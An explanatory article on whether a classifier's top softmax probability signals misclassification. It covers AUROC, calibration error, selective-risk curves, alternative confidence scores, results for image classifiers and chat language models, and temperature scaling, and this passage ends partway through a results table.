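# Softmax confidence as a signal of misclassification, and how ensembling changes it

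## What the top softmax probability is, and three ways to test it

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as medical scans into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and they usually produce a probability for every class along with a label. People who build systems around them often read the largest probability as the chance that the label is right. A hospital might send a scan to a radiologist whenever this probability falls below 0.9, and an engineer might run more networks on the same cases and average their outputs. These practices only make sense if the largest probability carries information about errors. Researchers test this in three ways, and a classifier can pass one test while failing another.

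### From raw scores to a top probability

A network that distinguishes K classes ends in a layer that outputs K real numbers, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they have no natural unit. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and fox, outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0.1 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum, 11.21, gives about 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox. The predicted class is cat, and the top probability is 0.66. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call this largest softmax output the network's confidence. Papers on error detection mostly call it the maximum softmax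 probability, or MSP. It owes much of its standing in that field to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), who proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as the simple method that more sophisticated ones should beat.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change them. Increasing the difference between two logits by 1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e, about 2.7. If the cat logit rises from 2 to 3, the top probability goes from 0.66 to 0.84. Hendrycks and Gimpel cite this fast growth when explaining why softmax outputs so often show high confidence.

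The softmax calculation does not guarantee that predictions with a top probability of 0.66 are correct 66% of the time. Training gives some reason to hope they are, because the usual training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class) is lowest, in expectation, when the output probabilities equal the true ones. But a network minimises that loss only on its training examples, so testing whether the probabilities are accurate for new inputs requires labelled data.

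A misclassification is a prediction whose class differs from the true label. A threshold is a cut-off on the top probability. A system accepts predictions at or above the threshold and sets the rest aside. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) defines a deep ensemble as several networks that start from different random weights, train independently on the same data, and have their output probabilities averaged. The ensemble's top probability is the largest entry in that average, and the definitions of misclassification and threshold apply to ensembles unchanged.

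### Three meanings of "reliable"

Calling a confidence score reliable can mean three things. It can mean that right answers score higher than wrong ones, which is called ranking and depends only on the order of the scores. It can mean that the scores are accurate as probabilities, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, which is called calibration. Or it can mean that some threshold keeps most of the predictions and few of the errors.

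*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) treats ranking and calibration as separate tasks. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticizes research on predictive uncertainty for often conflating the two under vague aims such as "meaningful confidence values". The table below illustrates all three tests with ten invented predictions, listed in order of top probability. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at that row.

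| Rank | Top probability | Prediction | Share accepted (coverage) | Error rate among accepted (selective risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.70 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
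| 10 | 0.55 | right | 100% | 30% |

### Ranking and AUROC

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct predictions that score above a threshold against the share of wrong predictions that do, as the threshold falls. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of language models that forecast events, describes this as how often you would win a bet that the correct prediction has the higher confidence. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

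Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong. Two right predictions score above the mistake at 0.95, five above the mistake at 0.80, and six above the mistake at 0.60. So 13 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. On a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel call debatable, values from 0.6 to 0.7 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent.

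AUROC is calculated over whatever mistakes a classifier makes, so it can mislead anyone comparing two classifiers. Suppose the last prediction in the table, the one at 0.55, had also been wrong. Accuracy would drop from 70% to 60%, but AUROC would rise to 0.79, because the new mistake ranks below all six remaining right answers and 19 of the 24 pairs are now in order. Jaeger and colleagues warn of this effect when a method for producing confidence scores also alters the classifier, because the method may add easily detected errors that raise its AUROC.

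### Calibration and ECE

Calibration depends on the absolute confidence values. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct. In the table, the mean confidence is 0.823 and the accuracy is 0.70, so this classifier is overconfident by about 12 percentage points on average.

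An average over everything can hide a great deal, since too much confidence in one place may cancel too little in another. The expected calibration error, ECE, therefore sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

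The ten predictions fall into three of the five equal bins between 0 and 1. The six predictions above 0.8 have a mean confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.83. The two between 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.50, and the two between 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean confidence of 0.575 and an accuracy of 0.50. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is 0.123. With ten bins instead of five, it rises to 0.233.

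The difference arises because errors partly cancel inside the wider bins. In the coarse version, the wrong answer at 0.80 and the right answer at 0.70 share a bin, so their errors partly offset each other. In the fine version, each has its own bin, and one confidence is 0.80 too high while the other is 0.30 too low. Using only ten predictions exaggerates the problem, but it persists with realistic test sets. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that binned estimates are sensitive to the number of bins and can even be zero for a miscalibrated model. They also restate a proof that, for a yes-or-no outcome and the squared version of the gap, every estimator is badly off for some distribution of data, by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows. Any guarantee needs an assumption, such as that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes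 only gradually with confidence. A difference of about a percentage point in ECE between two models is therefore weak evidence unless the binning is the same and the test set is large.

ECE also counts gaps of the same size equally, regardless of confidence level. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that a gap of 0.05 means very different things depending on the confidence. At a confidence of 0.55, it means an error rate of 50% instead of the implied 45%, but at 0.95 it means 10% instead of 5%, twice as many mistakes as the user had reason to expect.

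### Coverage, selective risk and the area under their curve

Selective classification accepts a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A threshold of 0.90 accepts the top five predictions in the table, one of which is wrong, so coverage is 50% and the error rate falls from 30% to 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 improves both, accepting six predictions with an error rate of 17%. Raising it to 0.95 leaves three predictions and an error rate of 33%, worse than accepting everything. A stricter threshold lowers the error rate only if the additional predictions it rejects are wrong more often than the ones it keeps.

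Users often have a maximum error rate in mind. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, report coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of inputs a system can accept while at most one in twenty accepted answers is wrong. They choose the threshold on held-out labelled data. This measure would be useful to a hospital that tolerates a 5% error rate, but a hospital with a different tolerance would need coverage at a different risk level.

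AUROC is not enough to answer that question, because it averages over all pairs, from the top of the list to the bottom, and very different lists can have the same value. Suppose the mistakes in the table were the fourth, fifth and tenth predictions. The number of right answers above them would be three, three and seven, which is again 13 out of 21. But the top three predictions would all be correct, and accepting the top five would give an error rate of 40%, double the earlier figure. Setting a threshold therefore requires looking at the errors around it.

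Researchers who compare methods usually do not know the eventual requirement, so they want one number that covers all thresholds. Geifman and colleagues plot selective risk against coverage and take the area under the curve (AURC), where lower is better. On a finite test set without ties, AURC is the average of the selective risks from accepting the most confident prediction, then the top two, and so on until every prediction is accepted. For the table, it is the mean of the last column, 0.212.

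Raw AURC depends heavily on accuracy. If confidence were pure noise, any accepted subset would have the same expected error rate as the whole, and AURC would equal the overall error rate. A classifier with 95% accuracy and random confidence scores would get 0.05. The ten predictions above get a worse score, 0.212, even though their ranking is weak but better than chance.

Excess AURC is meant to remove this advantage by subtracting the area that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would leave. If the three mistakes were at the bottom of the table, the selective risk would be zero up to 70% coverage and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. That averages 0.065, so the excess is 0.147. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe the same quantity as the area between the actual curve and the best attainable one. Geifman and colleagues illustrate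 it with a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network was wrong on about 29% of all test images and about 6% of the more confident half. With a perfect ranking, it would have made no mistakes until coverage reached 71%.

The subtraction only partly removes the effect of accuracy. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compare two hypothetical classifiers that each assign the same confidence to every prediction, so neither can rank its predictions. One is right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Their excess AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18, but a pure measure of ranking would be the same for both.

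Another objection to AURC is that it weights confident mistakes too heavily. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites AURC as a weighted count of errors, with weights that rise steeply with confidence. In the table, the single mistake at 0.95 accounts for about two thirds of the total. This weighting may be desirable, since confident mistakes are the dangerous ones. But in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found that many of the most confident apparent mistakes on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, were ambiguous or mislabelled images. They proposed AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones, so it measures the average risk of an undetected failure.

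### Where the tests come apart

A classifier that outputs a confidence of 0.70 for every input and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every correct answer ties with every wrong one, and a threshold can only accept all the answers or none. Martin-Maroto and colleagues use a flat profile of this kind to show that a perfectly calibrated score can contain no information about individual answers.

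Halving every confidence in the ten predictions lowers the largest to 0.495 and the smallest to 0.275. Mean confidence falls to 0.41 against an accuracy of 0.70, so the confidences are now far too low. Their order has not changed, so AUROC is still 13/21, as it is after any strictly increasing change to the scores, and the selective risk at each level of coverage is also the same. However, a threshold fixed beforehand no longer works. A cut-off of 0.90 used to accept five predictions and now accepts none, and the user has to find out that 0.45 is the equivalent cut-off. Ranking determines which trade-offs between coverage and error are possible, and calibration helps a user find the right one without a new search. Calibration is also easier to repair after training than ranking, often with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number.

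Galil and colleagues give an example in which the choice of test changes which model looks better. Two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and outputs 0.95 on every prediction. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model A has the better ECE, at 0 against 0.4, and a much lower AURC. But an investor can act only on Model B's 0.6 predictions and never lose, while each of Model A's predictions has a 5% chance of being wrong and its constant confidence doesn't help identify the errors. AUROC reflects this difference, at 1 for Model B and 0.5 for Model A. If the task were a weather forecast that had to go out every day, Model A would be the better choice because abstaining would be impossible.

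The same thing happens with real networks, though less neatly. Galil and colleagues tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold raised the accuracy of its accepted predictions above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% at every coverage below one half, so it was the only one of the two that a user with a 95% requirement could use.

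Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, ran all three kinds of test on a single ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 7.08% of 10,000 test images. The top probability had an AUROC of 0.923 and an ECE of 0.049, and the 5,000 most confident predictions included 8 errors (0.16%). The top probability therefore ranked predictions well, although the network was still somewhat overconfident. Gogulapati also fitted two composite scores that estimate the chance of an error. The first combined the top probability with the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The second also included the distance between the image's internal representation and the typical one for its predicted class. Adding this distance improved ECE from 0.026 to 0.019 but lowered AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Gogulapati says the gain in ECE is too small to rely on because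 it rests on few errors. The drop in AUROC is much larger than the noise from the choice of test images, though the experiment covers only one training run.

Even with the good ranking, Gogulapati still had to choose a threshold, and did so using labelled calibration images and a statistical bound meant to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. With 1,000 calibration images, the rule for the top probability accepted 84.8% of the test set, and 2.06% of the accepted predictions were wrong. With 250 images, the bound was looser, so the threshold had to be stricter, and the same network with the same ranking could accept only 70.8% of the test set.

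## How well the top probability ranks right answers above wrong ones

In theory, the top probability should be good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The theoretical argument holds exactly for an idealised network but only loosely for trained ones, so most of the evidence for the score comes from measurements.

### The ideal argument

The argument assumes that the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities. The true probability of a class for a given input is the share of identical-looking inputs that belong to that class. If 66% of the photographs that look exactly like a given photograph show cats, an ideal network outputs 0.66 for cat. The network predicts the class with the largest output, so its top probability is the chance that the prediction is right.

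No other score computed from the same input can therefore rank better. Suppose a system must accept 500 of 1,000 predictions. The expected number of right answers among them is the sum of their chances of being right, which is largest when the system accepts the 500 predictions with the highest chances. The same holds at every level of coverage. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, call this result Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by Chow.

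Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give the counterpart for AUROC. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result that the best way to separate two groups is to sort observations by how many times more likely each one is in one group than in the other. When the groups are right and wrong predictions, this ratio rises with the chance of being right, so sorting by that chance gives the same order.

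Even the best possible ranking can be mediocre. Suppose an ideal network is right 90% of the time on half of its inputs and 60% of the time on the other half, with matching top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Its AUROC is only 0.70, because many right answers come from the harder half and some wrong ones from the easier half. Only additional information, such as a second photograph of the same animal, could improve on that.

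### What fails in a trained network

The steps after the initial assumption are mathematics, so the assumption is the weak point. A network trains on a limited number of examples, so its outputs are at best estimates of the true class probabilities. Cattelan and Silva add that developers often tune modern classifiers for accuracy on held-out data and pay less attention to the quality of the probabilities.

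Good ranking doesn't require correct probabilities, however, because only their order matters. Mistakes in the order lower AUROC gradually. If the network in the last example gave the wrong one of its two scores to a tenth of the inputs in each half, AUROC would fall only from 0.70 to 0.66. A network that is only roughly right about which inputs are hard therefore still has a useful score.

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real selective classifier and a perfect one into four parts. The first is label noise among the accepted inputs, which even the ideal network can't avoid. The second is the difference in accuracy between the trained classifier and the best possible one on those inputs. The third is ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs, and the fourth is the sampling error of a finite test set. Only ranking error is a fault of the confidence score.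 In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) counts five sources and uses the breakdown to explain why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

### The first measurements

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers on a range of tasks, split each test set into right and wrong predictions, and measured how well the top probability separated the two groups. The networks were simple even for 2016. For example, the IMDB film review model was a linear classifier that averaged word vectors.

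| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Mean top probability of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Reuters, news stories in 40 subjects | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
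| Parts of speech, Twitter | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The last two columns can both be high because AUROC depends only on the order of the top probabilities. On CIFAR-10, wrong answers had an average top probability of 0.80, but in 93% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer's was higher. That is excellent on the rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed.

Hendrycks and Gimpel took the high averages as a sign that the top probability is misleading on its own. The averages are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because they cover only wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated classifier that was right 95% of the time and gave every answer a top probability of 0.95 would also average 0.95 on its wrong answers.

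A high AUROC is also a poor guide to how many flagged predictions will be wrong when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore measured precision, here the share of flagged predictions that are errors, and averaged it over all thresholds, weighted by the errors each one adds. On CIFAR-10, flagging predictions with a low top probability gave an average of 43%, more than eight times the 5% for random flagging. On average, then, more than half of the flagged predictions were still correct.

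### Comparisons with more elaborate scores

Many researchers later tried to improve on this baseline, often testing their methods on different data and against different alternatives. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from these separate lines of work on the same six image datasets. They included three methods that train a network to produce its own confidence score, as well as the entropy of the softmax output, the largest logit, and several scores based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network on repeated runs.

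None of the published methods beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the top probability had an AURC of 0.062 (lower is better), while the three methods with a specially trained score had between 0.096 and 0.143. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, with 0.070 for the top probability and 0.073 to 0.091 for the other three. Averaging the softmax outputs over 50 dropout runs lowered the AURC to 0.053 on the wildlife photographs and 0.067 on CIFAR-100, partly because it raised accuracy. The main exception was images of classes absent from training, on which other scores often beat the top probability.

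Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can damage the ranking. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. Once the top logit leads every other by about 17, the top probability typically rounds to exactly 1, and all such predictions tie. On CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the predictions of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With the same logits, its AUROC was 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit, so a poor result for the top probability may be a rounding artefact. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit precision or temperature scaling before the softmax.

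Galil and colleagues tested 523 networks on ImageNet, using the top probability as the score for each. The best, a large vision transformer, reached an AUROC of 0.885 and could answer 47% of the images with 99% accuracy. Some other vision transformers were much worse at this ranking, even with similar amounts of training data, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers found no clear explanation in the training settings either.

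Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether their training included distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of another network, the teacher. Distillation almost always improved AUROC, even when the teacher's own ranking was poor. Dropout made ranking worse in their tests, which seems to conflict with the benefit that Jaeger and colleagues saw, but the two studies used dropout differently. Galil and colleagues applied it to ready-made ImageNet networks, averaged the predictions from 30 runs instead of 50, and used the entropy of that average as the score.

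A more accurate network doesn't necessarily rank its errors better. In the DLA family of networks, AUROC improved as the networks became larger and more accurate, but in the XCiT family it got worse.

Later work on other kinds of input has mostly supported the baseline. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested classifiers that recognise human actions from video combined with optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. On the Kinetics-600 dataset, the top probability had an AUROC of 0.873, against 0.813 for the largest logit and 0.801 for the energy score, a measure of the overall size of the logits. It also beat both on two other datasets. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of cooking videos, all three had AUROCs between 0.765 and 0.769.

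### Networks with an unusually poor ranking

EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest AUROC of the 523 networks, despite its high accuracy. Cattelan and Silva asked whether such a network lacks information about its errors or whether the top probability fails to reflect it. They took 84 trained ImageNet classifiers and changed only the formula that turns logits into a confidence score.

Dividing each excess AURC by the value that a random score would give for the same classifier allows comparison between classifiers of different accuracy. A perfect ranking scores 0 on this scale and a random one scores 1. EfficientNet-V2-XL scored 0.44 with the top probability and 0.19 with the logit margin, the difference between the two largest logits. The best formula lowered the score to 0.17. This removed more than half of the excess without changing the network, so the logits must already have contained the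 information needed for a better ranking.

The best formula starts by subtracting the mean logit μ from every logit. It then divides the largest result by a measure of the size of the whole set:

score = max_k (z_k − μ) / (Σ_k |z_k − μ|^p)^(1/p)

A large exponent p makes the sum depend mostly on the largest entries. The value of p is chosen on labelled held-out images, and fewer than 500 were enough to choose it nearly optimally for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

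An invented example with 1,000 classes shows how the top softmax probability can rank two images in the wrong order. For image A, the top logit is 7, the runner-up is 1 and the other 998 are all 0. For image B, the top logit is also 7, but the runner-up is 6.5 and the other 998 are −5. The top class leads by much more in A, yet its probability is 0.52 in A and 0.62 in B. This is because the 998 unlikely classes in A, though each has a small probability, together account for almost half of the total. The logit margin (6 for A, 0.5 for B) and the normalised score with p = 4 (about 1.00 for A, 0.86 for B) both rank A higher.

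Cattelan and Silva suspect that something like this happens in the networks they repaired. Contrary to their expectations, networks with very high top probabilities tended to rank well already, and those with lower, more evenly spread ones had the most to gain. Overconfidence therefore doesn't necessarily harm the ranking, but underconfidence may. They had not established the cause, but possible causes include label smoothing, which trains a network towards less than full probability for the correct class, and mixup, which trains it on blends of two images and their labels.

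The repair noticeably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, including the older VGG16, none of the formulas clearly beat the top probability, and some were worse. Cattelan and Silva's explanation is that if training has already made the outputs good estimates of the class probabilities, a simple change of formula is unlikely to improve on them. After the repair, ranking the classifiers by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose error rate had not fallen below 5% at any threshold, could now classify 55% of the images with a 2% error rate.

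### Whether stability adds anything

All the alternative formulas above use the logits from a single run. Another method is to alter the image slightly and check whether the predicted label changes, since a label that changes when a photograph is rotated by two degrees seems fragile. Kalita and Singh tested this in 201 evaluations across several families of image classifiers.

The consistency score is based on six altered copies of each image, made using a small rotation, changes in brightness and contrast, added noise, blur, and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in the top probability. The table gives AUROC for four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and then frozen, with only a new final layer added for each dataset.

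| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (photographs) | Intel (scenes) | OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Logit margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Negative entropy | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.782 | 0.870 |
| Consistency score | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.693 | 0.819 |
| Largest logit | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
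| Energy score | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.784 |
| Label stability alone | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.700 |

The top probability, the margin and the entropy rank right answers above wrong ones about equally well because they measure similar things. With two classes they would give exactly the same order, since each would depend only on the size of the difference between the two logits. The largest logit and the energy score also depend on the overall level of the logits. The usual training loss doesn't keep that level comparable from one image to the next, because the level has no effect on the softmax output.

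The consistency score did worse than the top probability in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by 0.057 on average (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The top probability was ahead on average in every family of networks, though its lead was smaller for vision transformers (0.036) and for networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 (0.016). Among frozen-network predictions with a top probability of at least 0.90, where a user would most want a second score, label stability was no better than chance at finding the remaining errors.

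Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Altering an image moves its logits, and the label flips only if another class catches up with the predicted one. In the earlier example with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the margin is 1. A flip from cat to dog requires dog to gain at least 1 on cat, for instance by rising 0.5 while cat falls 0.5. The length of that movement, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is about 0.71. This is the shortest movement that can cause the flip, and in general:

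margin ≤ √2 × length of the movement in the logits

Whether a label flips therefore depends on the original margin, which the original output already contains, and on how the logits move. Stability can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same original logits tend to move differently. If they don't, then by the Neyman–Pearson argument no score that includes stability can beat the best score based on the original logits alone.

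To test this condition, the images in each of 84 runs were sorted into ten groups with similar margins. Within these groups, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance. The condition concerns images with the same full set of logits, while this test held only the margin roughly constant. But a more direct check gave a similar result, with label stability adding just 0.001 to the AUROC of a model that already used the top probability and the margin.

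A prediction can also be stable but wrong. On the retinal scans, the frozen networks were right only about 63% of the time, but more than 91% of the altered copies kept their label. One reason was that some diseases were rare in the training data and common in the test data. A frozen network recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, deposits under the retina, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as any others.

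For networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image gave an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for the ordinary top probability. On a more varied set of 13 networks, averaging gave no gain. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts the study's prediction that no score based on altered copies would beat the ordinary top probability on clean images. It is still compatible with the study's theory, because averaging can bring the outputs closer to the true class probabilities. Measuring how much the predictions differed between copies helped only where something had distorted the original confidence, such as added noise or a deliberate attack.

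The experiments covered mild alterations and mostly small images. Strengthening the alterations or removing the top-probability component made the consistency score worse, but a different set of alterations might still do better on large photographs.

### Language models on multiple-choice questions

A language model also ends in a softmax, which gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it could produce next. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the answer letter. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) did this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* for 14 chat models on five sets of questions, with two wordings of the instructions and almost 600,000 responses in total.

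The softmax in this study covered the whole vocabulary, not just the options A to D. If a model gives "B" a probability of 0.5, the rest may be on other letters or on a word that would begin a longer reply. A low top probability can therefore reflect uncertainty about the format as well as the answer. Plaut and colleagues asked for only a letter, and most models nearly always complied. The researchers counted responses without a recognisable answer as wrong and gave them zero confidence, which makes these errors easy to detect, but only 0.3% of responses were of this kind.

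The top probability tended to rank right answers above wrong ones better in more accurate models. Across the 14 models, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83. Falcon 7B got 29% of the questions right and had an average AUROC of 0.518, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance. GPT-4 Turbo got 87% right and had an AUROC of 0.855. Most models were clearly overconfident, but the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

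Plaut and colleagues conclude that ranking should keep improving as models become more capable. The overall trend supports this, but models of similar accuracy sometimes differed widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B both answered about 67% of the questions correctly, yet their AUROCs were 0.757 and 0.599. Galil and colleagues' results for image classifiers are another reason for caution, because higher accuracy went with better ranking in some model families and worse ranking in others.

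AUROC also varied with the type of question. It averaged only 0.579 on WinoGrande, where a model has to work out whom or what a sentence refers to, and 0.678 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Accuracy was about the same on both, at 59% and 58%. The authors suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately misleading sentences lead models to make confident mistakes, though GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.777 on WinoGrande.

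Even a moderately accurate ranking improved decisions. Plaut and colleagues let each model abstain when its top probability fell below a threshold chosen using 20 labelled questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and an abstention scored zero. Per 100 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When the penalty for a wrong answer was only one point, GPT-4 Turbo gained just 0.3, because it had few errors to avoid and missed out on a point each time it abstained on a question it would have answered correctly.

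All 14 models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers told them to answer without explanation. The results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning such a model writes may already determine which letter it picks, so the probability of that letter could be close to 1 even when the reasoning is unsound.

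## Why correcting the probabilities barely changes their ranking

A network's top probability can separate right answers from wrong ones well and still be too high, as it was for most of the chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested. Correcting the overall level is easy and often takes only one extra parameter. But the most common corrections barely change how answers rank by confidence, so they do little to help a user find the wrong ones.

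### Where the overconfidence comes from

Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a standard finding about modern networks. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate but much too confident, with an ECE of 0.165. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.049. The result surprised the researchers because a 2005 study had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks.

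In their explanation, a network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the true class from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network can do this for almost all of its training images. Its confidence also rises on new images, where it makes far more mistakes.

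Guo and colleagues saw this happen while training a ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the network's probabilities on test images got worse, as measured by the loss, even as its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), and in networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The researchers don't claim that these factors cause poor calibration.

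Not every network is overconfident, however. Cattelan and Silva's results suggest that some of the ImageNet networks they repaired were underconfident. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022), by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, cites a study by Minderer and colleagues that found recent non-convolutional image models to be well calibrated. A newer paper, *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), gives ECEs from 0.014 to 0.175 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, depending on the calibration method. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these figures alone don't show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. ResNet-50 is also a decade-old design and a poor guide to current models.

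### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and a temperature below 1 concentrates them on the top class. The logits 2, 1 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox gave cat a probability of 0.66. At T = 2 this falls to 0.50, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 0.86. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

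Developers choose the temperature T after training, with the network's weights fixed. They run the network on held-out labelled data and pick the value that gives the lowest average loss. Suppose a two-class network gives a top probability of 0.95 to each of 100 held-out predictions and gets 80 of them right. Its average loss is 0.64. Lowering the top probability to 0.80 reduces the loss to its minimum, 0.50. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a difference of 2.94 between the two logits, and 0.80 to a difference of 1.39, so the best temperature is 2.94/1.39, or about 2.1. On real data, confidence varies between predictions and the same temperature applies to all of them, but finding the best one still takes a fraction of a second.

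Guo and colleagues compared this method with several others, including histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin. The table gives some of the resulting ECEs.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
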